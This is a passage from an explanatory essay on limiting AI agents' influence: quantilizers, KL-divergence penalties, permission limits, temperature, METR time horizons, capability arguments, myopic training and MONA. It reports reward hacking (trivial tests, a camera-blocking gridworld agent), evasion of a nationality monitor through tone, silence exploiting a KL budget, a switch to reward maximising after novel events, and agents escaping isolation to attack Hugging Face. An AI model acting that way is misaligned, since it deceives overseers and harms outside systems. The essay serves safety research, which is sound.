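This holds even if the developer doesn't know the cost. If ordinary human behaviour causes an average of $50 of unnoticed damage per task, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 causes an average of at most $5,000. It would reach that figure only if all the damage came from the 1% of actions with the highest rewards.

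In the earlier example, one of 1,000 actions has an exceptional effect. If the base distribution is uniform and that action earns the highest reward, a maximiser always takes it. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 chooses evenly among the best 10 actions, so it takes the exceptional one 10% of the time. That is still 100 times as often as under the base distribution.

*When to use quantilization* recounts two further results of Taylor's. First, no strategy earns more expected reward than quantilization under the same cap. Second, when hidden effects can only be harmful, a strategy's largest likelihood ratio limits how strong a guarantee it can give on hidden cost, because all of that cost may lie on the action whose probability the strategy raises by the largest factor.

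The essay also describes when quantilizers are the wrong choice. If hidden effects can be very good as well as very bad, the base distribution may look acceptable only because the two cancel out. A quantilizer could keep the bad effects and lose the good ones, so its losses have no limit and only pure imitation gives a guarantee. If the possible losses are small, the developer might as well maximise the reward. Between these cases, quantilizing makes sense when actions that people take fairly often do much better than average.

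On long tasks, a quantilizer's bound loosens because the factors from each step multiply, as they do with any other cap. Choosing from the top 10% of actions at each of six steps allows up to a million times the expected harm of the base distribution. Choosing from the top 10% of complete plans allows only 10 times, but someone must then predict how whole plans will turn out. The bound also assumes that a plan does the same harm whether a person or the quantilizer carries it out. If other people respond differently because they know how the quantilizer works, the base distribution's record no longer limits the harm.

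### Penalties on average divergence

Developers of language models more often restrict training with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

KL = E[log(new probability / reference probability)],

where the average is over actions drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A cap of c keeps the KL divergence below log c, but a limit on the KL divergence doesn't imply any cap.

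The difference is large for rare harms. A total cap of 10 limits the KL divergence to about 2.3 nats and keeps a one-in-a-million harm below one in 100,000. A policy that satisfies only the 2.3-nat limit can raise the probability of the same harm to about 20%. The harm is then 200,000 times as likely. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 12.2, but it counts toward the KL divergence only in the fifth of runs where the harm occurs. With a limit of 13.8 nats, the agent could cause the harm in every run.

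Cohen and colleagues make a deeper objection. The reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose people never take some action, but the model's uncertainty leads it to assign that action a probability of 0.5%. An agent that matches the model exactly, taking the action 0.5% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

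Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of how people behave, and halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit of computer code it needs. For any explanation that fits the data, there is a second version that says "people behave like this until some new event happens, and after that they maximise the agent's reward". Both versions make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before then can separate them. If the addition takes 30 bits, the second version keeps at least about a billionth of the first version's weight throughout that time.

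An agent can therefore wait for something unprecedented and then switch to maximising its reward. The switch adds at most as many bits of KL divergence as there are in the extra code needed to specify it, however many steps follow. More training data helps very little, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after a huge amount of driving.

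They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent based on Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation, with more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral without this training wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation (a token is a word or part of a word).

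With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated this as neutral, so the agent reliably earned half a mark each time. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because after several silences the reference model was also likely to stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference model does in one of 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

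With the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. For example, a limit of 0.1 nats per token allows a total of 100 nats over 1,000 tokens.

A silent teacher is very different from an agent that escapes human control. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test whether maximising reward is a simple behaviour for a real model, and that no real system is the ideal imitator in the theorem. The theorem also allows that a strict enough budget could work. A program that plans well might take hundreds of bits to describe, so a total budget of 10 nats, or about 14 bits, could exclude it. However, the experiment shows that simpler bad behaviour can fit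 within such a budget.

Cohen and colleagues also propose making the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible explanation gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the people being imitated, so it never does anything they would never do. In an earlier paper, Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model, and someone must be available to answer its requests.

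### Restricting the interface

Permissions, spending limits and read-only access differ from caps because they remove some actions altogether. A forbidden action has zero probability at every step, so its probability stays zero however many steps the agent takes. If a bank refuses any payment that would take an agent above $500 a day, the agent can't spend more than $15,000 in 30 days, whatever its policy and however other people respond to it. The developer can rely on this limit on one kind of loss without having a value for L. A rule that no agent can change its own permissions also rules out the kind of change that earlier raised the transition range to its maximum.

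These limits hold only for what the interface controls. The bank's rule covers the $500 but not what the money buys, which might be an advertisement that starts a panic. A short list of actions limits how complicated an agent's behaviour can be at each step, but not the size of its effects. For example, an agent that can only choose whether to sound a tsunami alarm has just two actions, but sounding the alarm evacuates a coastline.

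Messages are the hardest case because almost every useful agent must send some. An agent with read-only access to a company's accounts can't alter them, but its report may lead a director to close a factory. Requiring a person to approve each serious action helps if that person can judge the action independently. If the agent explains the action, approval depends partly on how persuasive the agent is. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to find the few users they could manipulate.

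Technical restrictions can also have gaps, since even reading a web page means sending a request to a computer that someone else runs. The AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' systems, including some US government agencies' websites (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

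### The cost in usefulness

The bounds in this section apply to every event, so they limit success as well as harm. If the old agent completes 40% of its 100-step tasks and δ is 0.001, the new one can complete at most about 49.5%. With a total cap of 10, an agent can solve a problem at most once in 100,000 attempts if the reference policy solves it once in a million. People often want a more capable agent to find solutions that the old one would almost never find.

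Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback, expecting their approach to allow performance somewhat better than human but not the best possible. Restricting an agent's interface can also make it less useful. A coding agent that can't change files, for example, leaves its users to make every change themselves. Stricter caps can also increase computing time when the system has to discard many outputs before it accepts one.

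Restrictions limit what an agent can achieve much less when the reference policy already succeeds fairly often. An agent that completes half its tasks needs a total cap of 2 to complete all of them, and under that cap the probability of any harm can at most double. Prinster and colleagues' experiments also show that a cap can improve results when it keeps an agent away from attempts that would fail anyway. The developer can then measure the improved agent's risk and use that agent as the reference for the next update. Without new measurements, ten updates with a cap of 2 each would allow the probability of harm to grow by a factor of up to 1,024.

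## Can limits on capability keep an agent's influence bounded?

Caps and permissions restrict an agent that could otherwise do more. A developer might instead rely on the agent's own limitations. If the agent chooses imprecisely, its behaviour is smoother. If it can complete only short tasks, it takes fewer steps, and if it lacks the skills that large effects require, it can change its environment less.

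### Imprecise choice

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option can switch completely after a tiny change in scores, as with the earlier options worth 0.700 and 0.699. Some randomness removes the jump. Under the logistic rule, the probability of choosing option B over option A is

1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)),

where g is B's value minus A's, and the temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. The curve is steepest when the two values are equal, where its slope is 1/(4τ). That is 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 25 at a temperature of 0.01.

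With more than two options, each option's probability is proportional to e^(value/τ). The last column of the table applies this formula to the earlier example, in which one of 1,000 actions has an exceptional effect, assuming the agent's reward equals the shift it causes.

| Temperature | Steepest slope | Change in the probability of B when its value rises from 0.699 to 0.701 | Chance of taking the exceptional action |
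|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.05 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 250 | 0.46 | almost 100% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the agent barely reacts to the small change in B's value but still takes the exceptional action 95% of the time. Randomness makes an agent less sensitive to small differences in value, but it does much less to stop the agent from taking an action that is far better than the rest.

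Xu proves a smoothness result for agents that act over many steps. At each step the developer adds a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. The best policy is then unique and follows the logistic rule.

If every reward changes by at most ε, the value of each action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), as before. The gap between two actions can therefore change by twice that amount. Multiplying by the steepest slope, 1/(4τ), gives

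change in policy ≤ ε/(2τ(1 − γ)),

in total variation, in any one situation. The same limit holds for any number of actions. With γ at 0.9 and τ at 0.1, changing the rewards by 0.001 moves the policy by at most 0.05. Without the bonus, a tie between two actions could turn the same change into a move of 0.5.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes worse actions to earn the bonus. With k actions, the bonus is at most τ ln k per step, so the agent gives up at most τ ln k/(1 − γ) in total reward. For 10 actions and the same γ and τ, that limit is 2.3 on a scale whose maximum is 10. Dividing the temperature τ by ten cuts the possible loss to 0.23 but raises the limit on the policy's movement to 0.5.

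The tradeoff gets worse when the agent looks further ahead. With γ at 0.99, the developer needs a temperature of 1 to keep the policy's movement within 0.05, and the limit on lost reward rises to 230. That limit is uninformative because the reward scale is only 100. The true loss may be much smaller, but random errors do add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent must make 1,000 correct decisions in a row, and the right option is worth only 0.01 more than the wrong one at each step. To succeed half the time, it needs a temperature of about 0.0014, where the steepest slope is about 180.

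Language model developers more often penalise divergence from a base model than reward entropy. Xu points out that this penalty also breaks ties, in favour of whichever option the base model prefers. Raising a finished model's sampling temperature is a less reliable remedy, because an agent that checks its own work may correct an odd word and arrive at the same plan anyway.

### Smooth behaviour in a jumpy world

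Xu's theorem covers the step from rewards to behaviour. The step from behaviour to environment has its own constant, L, and the two constants multiply. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies in the earlier file-format example follows the logistic rule with a temperature of 0.01. Raising the new format's relative value by about 0.001 then raises each copy's probability of choosing it from 0.24 to 0.26, which is enough to make everyone else switch.

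Randomness also gives an agent some chance of taking every available action. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent choosing between a good action and a bad one valued 1 lower takes the bad one about once in 22,000 steps. It has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once within 10,000 steps, and once is enough to cause lasting harm if the action is irreversible. A deterministic agent with the same values would never take the bad action. For irreversible harms, a developer may therefore prefer to use a deterministic agent and also ban the action.

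### Imprecise responses from people

The environment often includes people who respond to a model, and how precisely they respond directly affects L. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) study people who alter their own features to win a favourable decision. In the standard economic model, everyone knows the rule exactly and makes a change only if approval is worth the effort or expense. Those who change therefore stop exactly at the cut-off, since going further would gain them nothing. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the resulting population must have a discontinuity unless the rule leaves the population unchanged.

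Suppose a lender's cut-off is 0.6, and every applicant less than 0.1 below it raises their score to exactly 0.6. If the density of scores is 2, a fifth of all applicants end up at 0.6. When the cut-off moves to 0.601, most of them move to 0.601 and the few who would now have to raise their score too far give up, so the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions is at least 0.2. It stays at least 0.2 however small the move is, so no finite L exists for this distance. The Wasserstein distance for the move to 0.601 is only about 0.0004, which gives an L of about 0.4. Whether perfect responses break bounded sensitivity therefore depends on which distance a guarantee uses.

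Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model of noisy response, in which each person reacts to the cut-off plus an independent error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Moving the cut-off by 0.001 then shifts the distribution of perceived cut-offs by about 0.008 in total variation. An applicant's final score depends only on their starting score and the cut-off they perceive, so the distribution of final scores can't shift by more than that, and L is at most about 8. If the errors are a fifth as large, the bound on L rises to about 40. Larger errors lower the bound, as a higher temperature does for an agent.

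Smoothness also helps with stability. In the standard model, no single stable decision rule exists if any randomly chosen share of the population doesn't respond strategically. Such a rule exists again if the overall response is smooth.

Real populations often show no jump at a decision threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003, which showed no visible jump at 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them to the next half star, although owners can post fake reviews. These patterns fit noisy response, but they would also appear if few people tried to game the rule. In the credit example, lenders also didn't all use the same cut-off.

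In their third case, the distribution of scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark until 2012, because teachers nudged students just over it while grading. The jumps disappeared after reforms largely removed the teachers' opportunity to do this. The teachers had exact knowledge of the rule and exact control over the outcome. An AI agent that prepares applications might give its users nearly the same knowledge and control. If so, an L estimated from human applicants would be too low.

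### How long a task an agent can complete

The coupling bound from the previous section grows with the number of steps, so an agent that can manage only short tasks would have a smaller bound. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon to track how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%.

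*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

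METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase in a year.

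Human working time converts only roughly into agent steps. If an agent takes one step per minute of human work, a 110-minute task has 110 steps and a 40-hour week has 2,400. With δ at 0.001, the coupling bound rises from about 10% for the task to about 91% for the week.

These figures may overstate what agents do in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with records from inside AI companies. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time at four-hour tasks. After Naam adjusts for unclear tasks and faulty tools, agents doing real research reach that success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

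That gap matters a great deal to an employer deciding what to delegate, but 80% reliability is the wrong standard for a safety bound, because an agent that succeeds at a harmful task one time in three can still do serious harm. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of their four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 13% in March. Even an agent that fails may take thousands of steps and change many files before it gives up, and the coupling bound counts all of them.

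A developer can impose a short horizon by stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps. This works only if a later run can't continue the earlier one's work. If the agent leaves notes or half-finished programs for the next run, the two runs amount to one longer task.

### Many agents at once

A short horizon gives much less protection when many agents work together. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). One agent would need about a century of continuous work to match those 880,000 agent-hours. If each agent took one step a minute, the team took about 53 million steps. To keep the coupling bound for such a team below 10%, δ would have to be less than about two in a billion.

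This is a worst case. In practice, a team may discard most of its members' mistakes, and if its project ends in a proof, the team can check the result. A team whose members act directly on outside systems has no comparable check.

Running many copies of an agent also makes rare successes likely. If one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into a system, 10,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance that at least one works. Agents that communicate can do better, since one that finds a way in can tell the others.

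Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate, and coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents eventually joined. A bound calculated for each agent separately would have missed this, because the agents' actions depended on one another.

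### Arguments from inability

Developers have most often cited limited capability to argue that a model lacks the skills to do serious harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes this as the standard justification for releasing models up to early 2025. Lawrence Chan of METR observed in the article that companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores.

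To make such an argument, a developer lists serious harms and works out which skills each would require. Testers then try to get the model to show those skills, giving it tools, good instructions and sometimes extra training. If the model still falls well short, the developer concludes that it couldn't cause the harm even if it tried.

A sound argument that an agent cannot cause a harmful outcome limits the range of the agent's influence, but not the slope. The argument holds however abruptly the agent's policy changes and however steeply the world responds to small changes, because no policy the agent could follow would reach that outcome. This makes relying on inability attractive for an agent whose goals nobody fully understands.

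Limits on capability can prevent only harms that take skill. An agent with the right permissions needs little skill to delete the only copy of some records or set off a tsunami alarm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such weak judgement may prevent some elaborate plans, but it may also make accidents more likely.

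Agents are also better at some tasks than others. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 69% of communication tasks but only 25% of tasks that involved writing software for running models, according to TechRadar. A developer who tested only the software tasks would learn little about what an agent could achieve by sending messages, which is the hardest kind of action to restrict.

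Weak skills can also combine. According to The Decoder, the security company Palo Alto Networks found that recent models sometimes joined several software flaws, each rated minor, into a critical attack path. Testing each flaw separately would not have revealed the danger.

A small test can't rule out a rare success. If a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 74% chance that all 300 attempts in a test will fail. Ten thousand copies making one attempt each would succeed about ten times. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it can't do a harmful task therefore has to state how many copies will run and how often each can try.

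### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's case for the safety of its own models relies heavily on the models' limited abilities. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins the argument about misalignment with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to cause harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern the models' alignment and the company's safeguards. The report's listed limitations include that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

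Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

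The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. Its conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors, since each new model is meant mainly to be more capable.

Limits on capability are harder to verify when existing tests are too easy for the models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the models had already reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests, so the claim that they lacked this capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

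By November, the margin had narrowed further. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why the argument has to be made again

Each new model needs fresh evidence of what it can't do, and new models are arriving faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. If the figure is right, evidence of what a model can't do now goes out of date in about half the time.

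An unchanged model can also gain abilities when someone gives it better tools, better instructions or a team of other agents to work with. Measurements also depend on the test set-up. When METR (2026) remeasured 14 models with revised tasks and new testing software, the models' estimated time horizons changed, although most stayed within the earlier margins of error. A developer whose model falls only slightly short of a dangerous skill should not count on that gap remaining after a change of software.

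A safety case can allow for some of these changes in advance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic's report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as well as future models within a stated scope. Such a scope has to exclude models with new abilities that would undermine the original argument. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that, for misalignment, assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than checking one model at its public release. Periodic assessment can also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

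### How much usefulness a limit costs

A general limit on capability that kept every agent harmless would remove much of what people want from agents. The skill that lets an agent repair a security flaw also helps it exploit one, and the ability to plan a week's work could also be used to plan misconduct. Companies are paying heavily for more ability. According to TechRadar, the median researcher at OpenAI spent an estimated $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

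Narrow limits may reduce a model's usefulness far less than broad ones, because most users never need the dangerous skill. For example, if biology questions make up 5% of legitimate requests and a filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, it blocks 0.1% of all legitimate requests.

Narrow limits still greatly hinder a few people, however. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's filters against biological weapons. Amodei says that even after months of work, filters that miss very few dangerous requests also block a significant number of harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.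 Amodei estimates that the delay used up a significant part of the company's lead of several months. He was defending the company's record and gave no figures for lost usefulness, but his account suggests that a company can keep a narrow limit and still sell a very capable model.

Anthropic's filters block a skill the model still has, so they protect only as long as nobody gets around them. A model that never learned the skill would be safer in this respect, although someone might teach it the skill later.

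Narrow limits work well against harms that depend on rare knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. They work poorly against the other routes to large influence described earlier, such as persuading an administrator to widen an agent's permissions or tipping a group into a new convention, because these take only ordinary skills in writing, planning and working with others. An open-ended agent without those skills would be of little use.

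## Can short-sighted training keep an agent's influence bounded?

Developers might also try to remove an agent's reasons for causing large effects. Myopic training rewards each action only for its immediate or near-term result. An agent trained this way gains nothing by changing its future environment, even if it has the skill to do so.

### A missing incentive and a bounded effect

In the earlier example, one of 1,000 actions has an exceptional effect. Suppose that action earns no extra reward now but makes every later task easier, for example by giving the agent wider permissions. An agent that maximises its total reward takes that action at the first opportunity. A myopic agent has no reason to prefer it, and if it chooses at random among equally good actions, it takes the exceptional one only about once in 1,000 steps.

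L is the same for both agents, but the myopic one reaches points of high sensitivity less often. An estimate of L based on ordinary experience is therefore less likely to mislead, but the worst case can still happen. The myopic agent has a 63% chance of taking the exceptional action at least once in 1,000 steps. If that action brings an immediate reward, the agent takes it every time.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, also distinguish removing an incentive for a behaviour from prohibiting the behaviour, which may still happen incidentally. They think developers should often want only to remove the incentive. For example, a news service should have no incentive to change its readers' opinions, but it shouldn't have an incentive to preserve them either, since good arguments ought to change people's minds.

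### When myopic training isn't myopic

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning methods that look myopic ignore later benefits. They built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where a system can do better by changing its own future data.

In one test, a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from the expected squared error at the next step. A system that minimises only its current error won't do this.

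The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Current move | Reward if it cooperated last time | Reward if it defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −1 |
| Defect | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gives the agent half a point more now but lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so a truly myopic agent defects. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it matters because it means the agent has learned to give up immediate reward to improve its own future environment.

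Ordinary gradient training almost always passed both tests, but population-based training often failed them. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It failed most often when populations were large and replacements were frequent, even though each learner's own training was still fully myopic.

The selection among learners restored the long-term incentive. A learner that keeps cooperating earns 0 per step and one that keeps defecting earns −0.5, so copying the top scorers spreads cooperation. This can happen even if each comparison uses the reward from a single step, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too.

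Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes failed even without selection among learners. With γ at 0, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. An agent that seldom changes its move mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, and defection follow defection, which earns −0.5. Averaging these rewards can lead it to value cooperation about as highly as defection. Krueger and colleagues saw this result only when they gave the agents a special starting point, which included an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that starting point, the agents always learned to defect.

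Setting γ to 0 is therefore not enough if another part of the development process selects for long-term results. A company might train each version of a chatbot on immediate feedback but keep whichever version retains the most users over a month. That choice could favour a version that makes users dependent on it, even though no training step rewarded dependence.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the environment for the next learner, so cooperating gives it no advantage over its competitors.

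Context swapping brought behaviour in both unit tests close to that of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent trained with context swapping cooperated more than half the time.

It did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less often. The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which selected for accuracy among 20 recommenders. Selection raised accuracy faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Selection increased the change only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and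 reduced it for less accurate ones.

Adding context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies become different over time and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. The same problem would arise for an agent that works for many companies, since no two companies are identical.

The recommenders with ordinary training also changed their users, because every recommendation in this simulation affects someone's interests. The mix of users typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Hiding the incentive slowed the change but did not bound it.

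### Foresight from an overseer

An agent that considers only immediate rewards is of little use for long tasks. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose that an overseer supply the foresight such an agent lacks.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the discounted total of its present and future rewards. MONA trains it to maximise

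reward now + approval now,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must give it without seeing what the action leads to. Suppose an agent asks an administrator for access to every company database. Ordinary training reinforces the request if the agent's later results improve, whatever the reason. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer expects the access to be useful and appropriate.

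The paper addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Its main theorem is about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect the reward it is maximising by affecting that thing. To find these incentives, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and looks for paths from the action to the reward.

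In ordinary training, an action affects the present situation, which affects the next one, and so on through to the final reward. The agent is maximising the rewards at every step, so it has an incentive to control every later situation. Under MONA, it maximises only the present reward and approval. Its actions still affect later rewards, but it has an incentive to control only the present situation, reward and approval.

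The theorem still leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the overseer, for example by making a bad plan look promising. It also gives no value for L or the transition range r. If the overseer approves of an action with enormous effects, MONA will train the agent to take it.

### What MONA did in three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

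In the coding environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked whether each test was correct but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

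In the loan environment, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

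The agent from ordinary training scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering a monitor for mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances sceptically. MONA's agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its results.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both boxes. With accurate approval, an agent trained to look one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training.

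Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. But they knew to check for that hack. A developer who doesn't know which hacks are possible can't choose the horizon this way.

### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer judges actions by their results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had it make the loan decision, and used the outcome as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because a summary that led the fixed model to the "correct" decision earned more approval.

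Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for an overseer to produce approval. At the safest end, the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is very restrictive, so they expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores the action by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

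Outcomes are usually the best evidence of whether a step was useful, so an overseer who never learns from them may keep approving bad plans. But if the overseer updates on outcomes after every run, the incentive that MONA removed gradually returns.

### Limits of MONA

MONA does not cover hacks that take only one step. In the coding environment, for example, the agent could have written a program that stored the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous within it. They say that for a very capable agent, this limit may be tight and its size uncertain. Deleting the only copy of some records takes one command, so an agent could do it in a single step however small the steps are.

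An agent may also have goals that didn't come from reinforcement learning. A language model first learns from human writing, and it may pick up a character that pursues long-term aims. MONA doesn't reward such aims, but it may not remove them.

Even without such goals, an agent can begin a hack by accident. If the first move earns a high reward immediately, the agent learns to make it and can then exploit the situation it has created. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search, since long hacks that look good to people are hard to find by luck. But because accidental hacks are possible, they can't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hack. A longer horizon also doesn't always make an agent better at earning reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

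MONA also lowers performance, because in practice the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. The MONA paper's example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players at the time and later proved brilliant. The paper does prove that the agent does at least as well as an expert if approval reflects how well that expert would do from each new situation. If the overseer has perfect foresight, the agent does as well as any agent could.

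For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, when developers could still usually detect and correct reward hacking. They expected the case for MONA to grow stronger as agents became more capable and their tasks became harder to judge.

### Later work on approval

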